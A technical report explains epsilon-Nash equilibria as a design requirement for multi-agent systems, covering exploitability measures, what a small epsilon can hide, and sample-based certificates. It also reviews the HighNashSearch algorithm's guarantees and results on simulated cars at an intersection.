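# Epsilon-Nash equilibrium as a specification for multi-agent systems, and how learned policies fall short of it

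## What an epsilon-Nash equilibrium promises and why a designer wants one

An epsilon-Nash equilibrium is a way for several decision-makers to behave such that none of them could gain more than a small amount, ε (epsilon), by changing only its own behaviour. When ε = 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, who proved around 1950 that every finite game has at least one. Economists mostly use equilibria to predict how firms or bidders will act. Computer scientists and engineers also use them as a requirement. A learning procedure should return behaviour for every agent in a system, and that behaviour should meet the condition for some ε the designer finds acceptable.

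The requirement suits systems whose agents have different owners, such as cars from several manufacturers at a junction, companies that defend linked networks, or programs that set prices. To check whether a procedure has met it, a designer has to rule out every alternative that any agent might adopt, and in most games of interest nobody can list the alternatives.

### Games, policies and deviation gains

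A *game* consists of a set of agents (or players), a set of actions for each agent, and a payoff function for each agent, which assigns a number to every combination of actions. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A rock-paper-scissors policy has to be random, because an opponent who can predict the move can beat it. In work on one-shot games, policies are usually called strategies. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (Yannakakis, 2008) distinguishes pure strategies, which pick one action, from mixed strategies, which pick according to a probability distribution. A *joint policy* $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ contains one policy for each agent. We write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of all agents except $i$, and $u_i(\pi)$ for agent $i$'s expected payoff when all agents follow $\pi$.

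Traffic and price competition unfold over time, so a one-shot game describes them badly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces the *Markov game* as the sequential extension of a one-shot game. It adds a state and lasts $H$ steps. At each step the agents choose their actions, and the state and joint action determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy now maps states to actions, and $u_i(\pi)$ is agent $i$'s expected total reward from the starting state.

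In a game with *hidden information*, the agents do not see the whole state. A poker player, for example, cannot see the opponent's cards. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) describes such a game by adding an observation function, which determines what the acting player sees. A policy can depend only on the player's *information state*, which is the sequence of its own observations and actions so far. Situations that look the same to a player share an information state, so the policy has to treat them alike. Simultaneous moves also count as hidden information, because neither player knows what the other is about to do.

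Now take some joint policy $\pi$ and ask what agent $i$ could achieve if it alone changed. Its *best response* is the policy that earns it the most while all the other agents carry on as before. Its *deviation gain*, which some of the literature calls regret, is the difference that the switch would make:

$$g_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi).$$

The gain never falls below zero, since the agent can always keep the policy it has. The joint policy is an *ε-Nash equilibrium* if

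$$g_i(\pi) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

If the other agents' policies stay fixed, agent $i$ faces a world with fixed rules, in which the others' behaviour is one more source of chance. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) states formally that finding a best response in a Markov game means solving a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem of reinforcement learning, in which one agent learns from rewards how to act in a changing state. Checking whether a joint policy for $n$ agents is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium therefore means solving $n$ single-agent problems. Finding such a joint policy is harder. For *general-sum* games (all games except two-player *zero-sum* ones, where one player's gain is the other's loss), theorists have strong evidence that no fast general method exists.

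### One number for several agents

A joint policy for ten agents has ten deviation gains, and papers usually reduce them to a single number, *exploitability*, though they do so in different ways. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* takes the maximum, which is the smallest ε for which the joint policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a standard software library for research on games, takes the sum and calls it NashConv. It reserves the word exploitability for half that sum in two-player games whose payoffs always add up to the same constant.

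$$\max_i g_i(\pi), \qquad \sum_i g_i(\pi), \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\big(g_1(\pi) + g_2(\pi)\big).$$

Rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, is enough to pull the three apart.

| Player 1 / Player 2 | Gain of player 1 | Gain of player 2 | Maximum | Sum | Half-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock / uniformly random | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always rock / always rock | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
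| Always rock / always paper | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the top row the half-sum is 0.5, but player 2 could gain 1 point by switching to paper. The bottom two rows have the same sum and half-sum, but one has twice the ε of the other. If a half-sum is $h$, ε can be as high as $2h$, and if the reported figure is an average over $n$ agents, ε can be as high as $n$ times that average. *Reinforcement Learning* defines its α-approximate equilibrium of a zero-sum Markov game by the sum. An α of 0.1 therefore keeps each player's gain at or below 0.1, but α is 0.2 when two players can each gain 0.1.

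The sum has one great convenience in zero-sum games. The terms $u_1(\pi)$ and $u_2(\pi)$ cancel, and what remains is

$$\max_{\pi_1'} u_1(\pi_1', \pi_2) + \max_{\pi_2'} u_2(\pi_1, \pi_2').$$

*Approximate exploitability* (2020) points out that this quantity can therefore be computed from two best responses, without knowing any equilibrium of the game. Rudolph and colleagues interpret half of it as the average winnings of a worst-case opponent that takes each player's seat half of the time.

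Some papers instead measure how far each player's policy falls short, in the worst case, of what equilibrium play would earn. *Approximate exploitability* does this, as does *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026), a study of poker agents that adapt to their opponents. The two players' shortfalls add up to the same total as their deviation gains, but the total can be divided differently between the players. Against a uniformly random opponent, a player who always plays rock has a shortfall of 1 but a deviation gain of 0, because every move does equally well against random play. The larger shortfall can also differ from the larger deviation gain. When one player always plays rock and the other always plays paper, both shortfalls are 1, but the larger deviation gain is 2.

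Any such figure also depends on the unit of payoff. *The Complexity of Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2026) states that multiplying all payoffs by a positive number $a$ turns an ε-equilibrium into an $a\varepsilon$-equilibrium, while adding a constant leaves ε unchanged. An ε of 0.02 is small when payoffs range from 0 to 5, but every joint policy satisfies it when they range from 0 to 0.02.

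### Reasons to specify an equilibrium

Suppose a designer supplies software for cars that share a junction, and each owner can alter the copy in their own car. If the designer chooses the joint policy with the highest total payoff, it may make one car wait so that three others can go, which gives the waiting car's owner a reason to rewrite its software. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no owner can gain more than ε by changing their car's policy while the other cars keep theirs. A self-interested owner will leave the software alone if writing and testing a new version costs more than ε, so on this reading the designer should set ε below that cost.

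The argument assumes that the payoffs in the model match what the owners want, and that each owner expects the others to comply. It also doesn't establish that the outcome is good. An equilibrium can leave everyone worse off than another outcome would, as the prisoner's dilemma below shows, and a general-sum game can have several equilibria with quite different payoffs.

In a two-player zero-sum game the same condition buys something stronger, which is protection against an opponent who complies with nothing. Such a game has a *value* $v$, the payoff of player 1 in any exact equilibrium. Let $\pi$ be an ε-Nash equilibrium. Player 2 can gain at most ε by switching, and player 1 loses whatever player 2 gains, so player 1 receives at least $u_1(\pi) - \varepsilon$ against any opponent. Player 1 could also gain at most ε, and a best response to any policy of player 2 earns at least $v$, so $u_1(\pi)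 \ge v - \varepsilon$. Put together,

$$\min_{\pi_2'} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2') \ge v - 2\varepsilon.$$

*OpenSpiel* cites this worst-case guarantee, which exact and approximate equilibria share, as the reason convergence to equilibrium has been a focus in zero-sum games. Rudolph and colleagues observe that in complex games, policies with low but positive exploitability tend to win reliably against the opponents they actually meet.

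An equilibrium policy gives up some winnings in exchange for this protection, because it does not adapt to exploit a weak opponent. Caen and colleagues measured the difference in Leduc Hold'em, a toy version of poker with six cards. They trained an agent to move away from equilibrium play when it could exploit an opponent's habits, and compared it with a near-exact equilibrium policy on the same deals. Across twelve opponents, the adaptive agent won 0.106 big blinds (a standard unit of stakes) per hand more than the equilibrium policy. It won 0.821 more against the most reckless bettor, but 0.171 less against a player who called slightly too often.

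The agent's safety was tested by having it play against the equilibrium policy, where it finished 0.050 big blinds per hand behind the baseline. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent can do well against an equilibrium policy and still lose badly to another opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing rock breaks even on average against the random equilibrium policy but loses every round to paper. Measuring the worst case requires finding a best response to the agent or proving a bound on how much one could win.

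None of this protection carries over to general-sum games, where a deviator's gain does not limit the other agents' losses. Even a change of policy that leaves the deviator's own payoff unchanged may lower another agent's payoff by any amount.

### What a small epsilon can hide

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. This report uses the following payoffs, with the row agent's payoff first.

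| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection pays more whatever the other agent does. Let the two play 100 rounds, and let each agent's payoff be its average per round. Consider the joint policy in which both cooperate until somebody defects and then defect for ever after. If both follow it, each earns 3. An agent that defects in round $t$ gains 2 in that round and then earns 1 in place of 3 in each of the $100 - t$ rounds that remain, so its total changes by

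$$2 - 2(100 - t).$$

This comes to −2 for $t = 98$, 0 for $t = 99$ and +2 for $t = 100$. The only profitable deviation is to defect in the last round, which raises the average by 2/100. Cooperation backed by permanent retaliation is therefore a 0.02-equilibrium.

In every exact equilibrium, by contrast, both agents defect in all 100 rounds. Suppose an agent cooperated with positive probability, and consider the last round in which this could happen. By defecting in this round instead, the agent would earn 5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0, depending on what the other agent does. Both agents already defect in all later rounds and earn 1 in each, and the agent would still earn at least that much by continuing to defect. It would gain overall, so the joint policy was not an equilibrium. A tolerance of 0.02 is therefore enough to allow an equilibrium with an average payoff of 3 rather than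 1.

Roy Radner published this kind of argument in 1980, for firms that choose how much to produce while total output sets the market price. Daughety (2009) reprints the paper, *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*. If firms accept near-optimal responses and the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, there are approximate equilibria with a cartel of any given duration. If there are many firms and the industry is short-lived, all the approximate equilibria are close to the competitive outcome. Customers pay higher prices under a cartel, so a designer cannot count on the slack in ε to benefit anyone except the agents.

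Whether agents' policies form an ε-equilibrium can depend on when the gain from deviating is valued. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, study a repeated prisoner's dilemma with discounted payoffs. Defecting in the last round gains 1 at the time, but valued from the first round, that gain is multiplied by the discount factor once for each round of delay. With a factor of 0.99 and an ε of 0.02, cooperation therefore qualifies as an ε-equilibrium if the last round comes at least 390 rounds after the first. They propose a stricter condition that values each deviation when it begins, under which the agents must always defect for every ε below 1. Similarly, in the 100-round game above, an agent that reconsiders just before the last round can gain 2, a hundred times the stated ε. The ordinary condition is therefore adequate if agents commit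 to a policy at the outset, but much less so if owners can intervene midway.

Averaging over chance has the same effect as averaging over time. Suppose that an unusual situation arises with probability 0.001, and that an agent which handled it differently would gain 10. The situation adds only

$$0.001 \times 10 = 0.01$$

to the agent's deviation gain. A joint policy with an ε of 0.01 may therefore contain a spot where the temptation is a thousand times ε, and a system that runs a million times will reach that spot about a thousand times. There is one limit to this. The deviation gain ranges over complete policies, so if the agent can bring the situation about on purpose, that counts. An agent able to raise the probability to one half at no cost has a deviation gain of 5, and the joint policy fails the test. What ε can hide is behaviour in situations that the agent cannot easily steer towards.

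A randomising agent can similarly include bad actions in an ε-Nash equilibrium. If it chooses an action whose payoff is 10 below the best with probability 0.001, its expected payoff falls by only 0.01. A *well-supported* approximate equilibrium rules this out by requiring every action an agent uses to be within ε of the best. *The Complexity of Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* uses a standard method to convert an approximate equilibrium into a well-supported one, which removes the probability from actions with payoffs far below that of a best response.

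The definition also covers only one deviator at a time. Suppose $n$ agents each choose 0 or 1. If all choose 0, everybody earns 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two earn 2 each and the rest get nothing. Any other combination pays everybody 0. When all choose 0, a single deviator drops from 1 to 0, so the joint policy is an exact equilibrium, but any two agents who coordinate can double their payoff. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, calls an equilibrium *k-resilient* if it withstands coalitions of up to $k$ players, and a joint policy *t-immune* if up to $t$ deviators cannot make the others worse off. A Nash equilibrium guarantees resilience only for $k = 1$ and no immunity ($t = 0$). This matters to a designer as soon as one owner runs two agents, since a single company's cars, for example, can deviate together.

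An ε-Nash equilibrium need not be close to an exact equilibrium, either, even in a two-player game with two actions each. However, a joint policy close enough to an exact equilibrium is an ε-Nash equilibrium, as Yannakakis explains.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 1.005, 1 | 100, 100 |

The row agent always does better with down, and against down the column agent does better with right, so the only exact equilibrium is down and right, where each agent gets 100. Up and left is still a 0.005-equilibrium, because the row agent would gain only 0.005 by switching alone and the column agent would lose by switching alone. But if the row agent did switch, the column agent could then gain 99 by switching too. A joint policy with a small ε can therefore be a poor forecast of where agents that keep learning will end up.

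In this game, requiring an ε below 0.005 rules out the bad pair. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, prove a similar result for every two-player game. For any chosen distance, a small enough ε guarantees that every ε-equilibrium lies within that distance of an exact one. Distance here means the largest difference in the probability of any one action, so it can be at most 1. The required ε depends on the game and may be extremely small. With three players, they find that some games have a single exact equilibrium and approximate equilibria at a distance of almost 1 from it, even when ε is so small that its number of leading zeros grows exponentially with the size of the game. In practice, no amount of extra precision would bring such a joint policy near the exact equilibrium.

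How much the distance from an exact equilibrium should concern a designer depends on the purpose. If the aim is that no owner has much reason to rewrite an agent, the inequality $g_i(\pi) \le \varepsilon$ is enough, and the distance doesn't matter. In the prisoner's dilemma, the approximate equilibrium is far from every exact one and better for both agents. Distance matters when somebody uses the joint policy to estimate the exact equilibrium, for instance to predict prices or how often an attacker will choose a given target.

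### The true epsilon, and bounds on either side of it

Every joint policy has a true ε, the largest of its deviation gains. In small games one can compute it. In large ones, researchers have to work with bounds. A *certificate* is a proved upper bound $U$ on the deviation gains. A *found deviation* is a particular policy that does gain some amount $L$ against the joint policy. Together they enclose the true value:

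$$L \le \max_i g_i(\pi) \le U.$$

*Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) contains a simple certificate for one-shot games. It uses a vector with one entry for each of an agent's actions, equal to the action's payoff against the other agents' current policies minus the average payoff over all the agent's actions. The agent's deviation gain is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of this vector (the square root of the sum of squares). If all actions have the same payoff, the vector is zero and the agent has nothing to gain. If two actions have payoffs of 1.00 and 1.02, the vector is (−0.01, 0.01), its length is about 0.014, and the certificate is 0.02. This is exact for an agent that always plays the worse action, which can gain 0.02. But the certificate is also 0.02 for an agent that mixes the two evenly, which can gain only 0.01, and for one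 that already plays the better action, which can gain nothing. Such slack is typical, and a valid certificate can be far above the true gain.

Searching for profitable deviations, by contrast, gives a lower bound on ε. *Approximate exploitability* notes that computing exploitability exactly requires traversing the entire game tree, which is infeasible for a game such as heads-up no-limit poker, with about $10^{160}$ decision points. It proposes training an agent against the joint policy and measuring how much that agent wins. If the agent gains 0.3, the true ε is at least 0.3, give or take measurement error. If the agent gains nothing, the joint policy may be sound, or the training may have failed to find a weakness, so even many failed attempts do not prove that ε is small.

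### Certificates from samples: Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound

Exact payoffs are rarely available, so a designer estimates them by averaging over many simulator runs. A certificate based on these averages needs a bound on their error, which two standard results of probability theory provide.

Hoeffding's inequality concerns the average $\bar X$ of $m$ independent samples that all lie between $a$ and $b$ and have true mean $\mu$. For any error $t > 0$,

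$$P\big(|\bar X - \mu| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2mt^2}{(b-a)^2}\right).$$

The inequality needs no knowledge of the distribution beyond its range. Setting the right-hand side to a *failure probability* δ, the chance that the samples mislead, and solving for $m$ gives the number of samples that suffices:

$$m \ge \frac{(b-a)^2}{2t^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. So $K$ averages are all right with probability at least $1-\delta$ if each fails with probability at most $\delta/K$, and $\delta/K$ replaces $\delta$ in the formula.

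Suppose two agents have ten candidate policies each, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. There are 100 pairs of policies with two payoffs each, so the designer must estimate 200 averages. The designer wants all of them to lie within 0.05 of the truth, with a failure probability of 0.05. A single average would need $\ln(40)/0.005$, or 738 samples. All 200 together need $\ln(8000)/0.005$, or 1,798 simulator runs for each pair and 179,800 in total, since one run yields both agents' payoffs. Estimating 200 averages instead of one multiplies the runs per pair by only about 2.4, because the number of averages, $K$, enters the formula through a logarithm. Halving the error to 0.025 has a larger effect, multiplying the runs by four.

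These averages can certify an approximate equilibrium because a Nash equilibrium of one game is an ε-Nash equilibrium of any game with nearly the same payoffs, a fact that Mailath and colleagues use to motivate approximate equilibria. If every estimated payoff is within $t$ of the true one, a deviation that gains nothing in the estimated table can gain at most $2t$ in the true game, because the payoff the agent gives up and the payoff it moves to can each be off by at most $t$. The same bound holds when agents randomise over the ten policies, since an average of entries that are each off by at most $t$ is itself off by at most $t$. In the example, an exact equilibrium of the estimated table is a 0.1-equilibrium of the true table with probability at least 95%.

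Rare events increase the number of runs such certificates need. The formula contains the square of the payoff range, so if payoffs can vary by 10 and the designer wants an error of 0.01, estimating a single average at δ = 0.05 takes about 1.84 million runs. Fewer runs can give false reassurance. An event with probability 0.001 has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 runs, in which case the sample misses the gain of 10 that the event offers.

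The 95% also applies only to the deviations in the table. Each agent had ten candidate policies, and the certificate compares the equilibrium only with those ten and mixtures of them, so it does not cover an eleventh policy that an owner might write.

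## Cars at an intersection, with a joint policy checked before it is returned

In a small game, an algorithm can certify a joint policy by estimating the rules of the game and then computing the most an agent could gain by switching to any other policy, not just to one on a list of candidates. *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) presents a procedure based on this idea, HighNashSearch, and tests it mainly on simulated cars at an intersection. HighNashSearch checks every joint policy before returning it, and a theorem limits the probability that a joint policy passes the check without being an ε-Nash equilibrium.

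The procedure also looks for an equilibrium with high *social welfare*, which is the probability that an agent achieves its goal, averaged over all agents. It ranks candidate joint policies by social welfare, checks them from the highest down, and returns the first that passes.

### Four cars with conflicting goals

In the paper's main example, a blue, a green and an orange car drive from east to west, with the blue car in front, and a black car drives from north to south. At each step, a car either stays where it is or tries to move forward one place, and an attempt to move succeeds 95% of the time. The cars must not collide, and they have the following goals.

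- Black must cross the junction before green and orange.
- Blue must cross before black, and must stay a car length ahead of green and orange.
- Green must cross before black.
- Orange must cross before black.

The user writes each goal in SPECTRL, a small formal language with four constructs. A run satisfies "achieve *b*" if it reaches a state where condition *b* holds, and it satisfies "φ ensuring *b*" if it satisfies φ and *b* holds at every step. The other two constructs put two goals in sequence or offer a choice between them. The black car's specification is roughly "achieve (black has crossed, green and orange have not) ensuring (no collision)".

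A run either satisfies a specification or doesn't, so the payoff of agent $i$, $J_i(\pi)$, is the probability that a run of the joint policy $\pi$ satisfies agent $i$'s specification. If ε is 0.06, no driver can raise its chance of success by more than six percentage points. The payoff leaves out everything else a driver might care about, so a driver who is going to fail anyway has no preference in this model between a short wait and a long one.

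No joint policy can satisfy all four cars, because black and green must each cross before the other. Three cars can succeed if black waits until the others have passed, for a welfare of 0.75. But blue has to keep its distance from the cars behind it, and black can drive into the gap and cross ahead of green and orange, as its specification requires. The other three cars cannot prevent this, so the joint policy is not an equilibrium and HighNashSearch rejects it. The policy it eventually returns lets blue and then black succeed, while green and orange fail. Requiring stability in this example therefore reduces the number of successful cars from three to two, and welfare to about 0.5.

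### Listing the candidates

Even a small game has far too many joint policies to check them all. The number of deterministic joint policies grows at least as fast as $|A|^{|S|^{H-1}}$, where $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A|$ the number of joint actions and $H$ the number of steps. HighNashSearch uses the specifications to produce a much shorter list of policies to check.

The algorithm converts each specification into a graph whose nodes are subgoals, such as "black has crossed, green and orange have not", and whose edges are the stretches of driving that lead from one subgoal to the next. For every subset of the cars, it combines their graphs into one. A path through the combined graph is an order in which the cars might reach their subgoals. The black and blue cars have three paths, because either can reach its subgoal first or both can reach theirs on the same stretch. The algorithm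 then trains one policy per edge by single-agent reinforcement learning, as if a single driver controlled all the cars, and joins the edge policies along each path into a candidate joint policy. Finally, it simulates each candidate several times to estimate its welfare.

The length of the list does not depend on the number of states or steps, but it can grow exponentially with the number of agents and the length of their specifications. The list can also miss the best equilibrium. Jothimurugan and colleagues give an example in which blue no longer has to keep its distance. Blue could then wait in the middle of the junction until green and orange have closed up behind it, which leaves no gap for black, and three cars would succeed in an equilibrium. This manoeuvre is not among the candidates, so the algorithm returns an equilibrium in which only two cars succeed. The paper therefore claims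 a guarantee on ε but not on welfare.

### Punishment strategies

Cooperative training produces the candidate joint policies, and few of them are already equilibria. HighNashSearch adds threats to try to make them equilibria, such as the threat to defect forever in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in that game only if the policies depend on history in this way.

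In HighNashSearch, each car $i$ receives a *punishment strategy* against every other car $j$. Car $i$ follows its part of the candidate joint policy as long as all the others follow theirs. If car $j$ takes an action that the candidate does not prescribe, the other cars immediately switch to their punishment strategies against $j$ for the rest of the run. Because the candidates are deterministic, one wrong action proves a deviation. The punishment strategies may be random.

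Write $\pi^\tau$ for the candidate $\pi$ with a set of punishments $\tau$ attached. The best punishments against car $j$ are those that leave it with the least to gain, and the payoff that it can still reach is its *deviation value*:

$$\mathrm{dev}_j = \min_{\tau}\max_{\pi_j'} J_j\big(\pi_j', \pi^{\tau}_{-j}\big).$$

Punishments can make the candidate an ε-Nash equilibrium exactly when $\mathrm{dev}_j \le J_j(\pi) + \varepsilon$ for every car $j$. The definition of ε-Nash equilibrium considers only one deviator at a time, so the algorithm can compute the punishments against each car separately.

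The formula describes a two-player zero-sum game between car $j$ and a coalition of all the other cars. Jothimurugan and colleagues construct this game explicitly. Its state records the positions of the cars, the candidate's current stage, car $j$'s progress through its specification, and whether $j$ has deviated yet. Until $j$ deviates, the game overrides the coalition's choices with the actions the candidate prescribes. Afterwards the coalition may do whatever hurts $j$ most. With $|S|$ arrangements of the cars, $|M|$ stages and $|Q|$ levels of progress, the game has at most $2|S||M||Q|$ states. For 200 arrangements, 3 stages and 4 levels, this is 4,800, which is few enough to solve the game easily by working backwards from the last step.

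HighNashSearch is appealing largely because it avoids the hard problem of computing a general-sum equilibrium directly. It guesses a joint policy, then checks the guess by solving one zero-sum game per agent. If the list of guesses is bad, the method finds a bad equilibrium or none.

### The acceptance test

The transition probabilities are unknown, so the algorithm estimates them. In the initial state, it tries each joint action $K$ times and counts how often each next state follows. It repeats this in every new state it reaches until it finds no more. It then solves the zero-sum games in the estimated model to obtain an estimate $\widetilde{\mathrm{dev}}_j$ of each deviation value.

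For large enough $K$, all these estimates lie within a margin δ of the truth with probability at least $1-p$. (In this paper δ is the error margin and $p$ the failure probability.) HighNashSearch accepts a candidate if

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{dev}}_j \le J_j(\pi) + \varepsilon - \delta \quad \text{for every agent } j.$$

The test subtracts δ to allow for estimation error. Against the computed punishments, car $j$ can actually achieve at most $\widetilde{\mathrm{dev}}_j + \delta$, and the test requires this bound to be at most $J_j(\pi) + \varepsilon$. The soundness corollary follows from this and states that, with probability at least $1-p$, if HighNashSearch returns a joint policy, that policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

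The experiments set ε to 0.06 and δ to 0.01, so a candidate passed if no car could gain more than 0.05 in the estimated game. If the errors stay within δ, candidates with true gains of up to 0.04 always pass and those with a true gain above 0.06 never do. Between those values, the outcome depends on the samples.

The certificate covers deviations to any policy in the game, including ones that depend on the whole history. The algorithm estimates the model once, and the error bound covers every candidate it might test in that model, so a long list does not raise the risk of a false certificate. If the algorithm returns nothing, the corollary gives no information. There may be no equilibrium with the required ε, or the list may not contain one.

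### Results against two other algorithms

Jothimurugan and colleagues compared HighNashSearch with two alternatives. NVI (Nash value iteration) estimates the model in the same way, then works backwards from the last step. In each state it computes the equilibria of the one-step game and picks the one with the highest total payoff. It has a similar guarantee on ε. They adapted MAQRM, which has no such guarantee, from a method for cooperative teams. All the cars learn at the same time, each using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of every action in every state.

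Each algorithm ran ten times per set of specifications, with a limit of 24 hours per run and a similar number of samples. The figures for welfare and ε are averages, with standard deviations given where they exceed 0.03.

| Specifications | Algorithm | Welfare | Measured ε | Runs finished | Samples (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ¹: two cars against one | HighNashSearch | 0.33 | 0.00 | 10 | 1.78 |
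| | NVI | 0.32 | 0.00 | 10 | 1.92 |
| | MAQRM | 0.18 | 0.51 | 10 | 2.00 |
| φ²: four cars, blue need not keep its distance | HighNashSearch | 0.55 ± 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 | 11.53 |
| | NVI | 0.04 | 0.02 | 10 | 12.60 |
| | MAQRM | 0.12 | 0.20 | 10 | 15.00 |
| φ³: the four-car example | HighNashSearch | 0.49 | 0.00 | 10 | 11.26 |
| | NVI | 0.45 | 0.00 | 10 | 12.60 |
| | MAQRM | 0.11 | 0.22 | 10 | 15.00 |
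| φ⁴: three cars with compatible goals | HighNashSearch | 0.90 ± 0.15 | 0.00 | 10 | 2.16 |
| | NVI | 0.98 | 0.00 | 4 | 2.18 |
| | MAQRM | 0.23 | 0.39 ± 0.04 | 10 | 2.00 |
| φ⁵: two cars against three | HighNashSearch | 0.58 | 0.00 | 10 | 62.17 |
| | NVI | 0.05 | 0.01 | 7 | 80.64 |
| | MAQRM | – | – | 0 | – |

The two algorithms with a guarantee had a measured ε between 0.00 and 0.02. Under MAQRM, some car could always raise its chance of success by at least 20 percentage points, and by 51 in φ¹. Independent learning did not come close to an equilibrium, even with three cars and two actions each.

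The welfare of 0.49 in φ³ matches the outcome in which blue and black succeed. In φ¹, two cars must both beat a third, which must beat both of them. The pair could bring welfare to 0.67, but HighNashSearch reaches only 0.33, presumably because the third car, which starts one place nearer the junction, can always get there first. NVI does better than HighNashSearch in φ⁴, although only four of its ten runs finished in time.

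NVI's results for φ² and φ⁵ are the most instructive because its policies are measured as near-exact equilibria even though almost every car fails. The extended version of the paper reports a clearer case with three cars on a single lane. Car 0 must reach the midpoint before car 1, but cars 1 and 2 must reach the end before car 0. All three can succeed, and under HighNashSearch they always did. Under NVI, the measured ε and the welfare were both 0.00. No car achieved its goal, and none could have improved its chances by changing only its own policy.

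The fault comes from NVI working backwards and greedily choosing the locally best equilibrium at each step. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can lead to an arbitrarily bad equilibrium overall. A designer who cares about welfare therefore has to specify it separately.

### How many samples the theorem needs

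The guarantee depends on $K$, the number of samples for each state and joint action. The proof requires every estimated transition probability to lie within $\delta/(2|S||M||Q|H^2)$ of the true one. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over all transitions then give

$$K = \frac{2|S|^2|M|^2|Q|^2H^4}{\delta^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S|^2|A|}{p}.$$

Illustrative values for three cars are $|S| = 200$, $|A| = 8$, $|M| = 3$, $|Q| = 4$, $H = 10$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $p = 0.05$. Each transition probability must then be accurate to about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, and $K$ is about $1.9 \times 10^{16}$. The simulator must run $K$ steps for each of the 1,600 combinations of state and joint action, which would take almost a million years at a million steps per second.

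Jothimurugan and colleagues set $K$ to 1,000 in the experiments, according to an appendix of the extended version. Solving the formula for δ with this value gives a guaranteed error margin of about 43,000. Deviation values are probabilities, so even a margin of 1 would be useless. The corollary is correct, but with 1,000 samples it does not certify any of the policies in the table. The same applies to NVI, which relies on the same estimated model.

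The bound is arguably a very loose worst case. It allows for an error in every combination of arrangement, stage and progress that might come next, and it assumes that the errors are all in the same direction. But the cars' arrangement and actions fully determine the stage and progress, and three cars that each move or stay can reach at most eight arrangements in one step.

A sharper argument, which is not in the paper, uses these facts. Suppose that for every state and joint action, the estimated probability of any set of next arrangements is off by at most $t$. Over ten steps, the probability of satisfying a specification then shifts by at most $10t$, so $t = 0.001$ suffices for a δ of 0.01. Eight arrangements form 256 sets, which makes 409,600 probabilities to estimate for the 1,600 combinations, and Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound gives

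$$K \ge \frac{\ln(2 \times 409{,}600/0.05)}{2 \times 0.001^2} \approx 8.3 \text{ million}.$$

The simulator described earlier could collect these samples in under four hours. Most of the gap between the theorem and practice therefore comes from a loose proof, and a valid certificate for a game of this size looks feasible. It would still require about 8,000 times as many samples per combination as the experiments used. With 1,000 samples, even the sharper argument cannot guarantee an error below 0.91.

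The actual errors were probably much smaller than this. With 1,000 samples, an estimate of a 95% chance is typically off by about 0.007. Some transitions never appear in the samples. For example, when four cars all try to move, the outcome in which a particular three of them fail has a probability of about 0.0001, and 1,000 samples miss it almost nine times out of ten. But an outcome that rare can hardly change anyone's chance of success. A true error of around 0.01 is therefore plausible, though nobody has proved it for these runs. There is also some reason to expect a bias that makes punishments look more effective than they are, because the algorithm picks the ones that work best in the estimated model.

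### What the measured epsilon adds

The low measured values of ε are separate evidence that the policies are sound. Jothimurugan and colleagues measured ε by training each car in turn with Q-learning while holding the other cars' policies fixed, then recording the largest improvement. Because Q-learning may miss a car's best response, the result is only a lower bound on the true ε, even where it is 0.00.

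The search was reasonably strong, since the same method found gains of 0.20 to 0.51 against MAQRM's policies and a gain of 0.99 in one of the single-lane games. But policies with punishments may be harder to exploit, because a deviation that helps an agent at first can trigger a punishment that lasts for the rest of the run. A learner may need many trials to find the few deviations that come too late to punish.

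The simulator's transition probabilities are known to whoever wrote it, since they follow from the 95% chance that a move succeeds. A better check would have used them to compute each car's best response exactly, by solving one single-agent problem per car. This would have given the true ε instead of a lower bound.

The acceptance test has another gap. The proof treats $J_j(\pi)$, the payoff from complying, as known, but the algorithm estimates it by simulating the candidate. If the estimate is 0.02 too high, a policy that passes at an ε of 0.06 may have an ε of 0.08. The proof shows that the estimated model gives every payoff to within δ, so an easy repair would be to compute $J_j(\pi)$ in that model as well and subtract 2δ instead of δ in the test.

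### Restarts and observable actions

To try each joint action $K$ times in every state, the algorithm must be able to return to any state it has visited. A simulator can easily do this by saving and reloading its state, but with real cars someone would have to recreate the same near miss for every trial. Jothimurugan and colleagues note that other algorithms can learn the punishment games from complete runs alone, though they need somewhat more samples.

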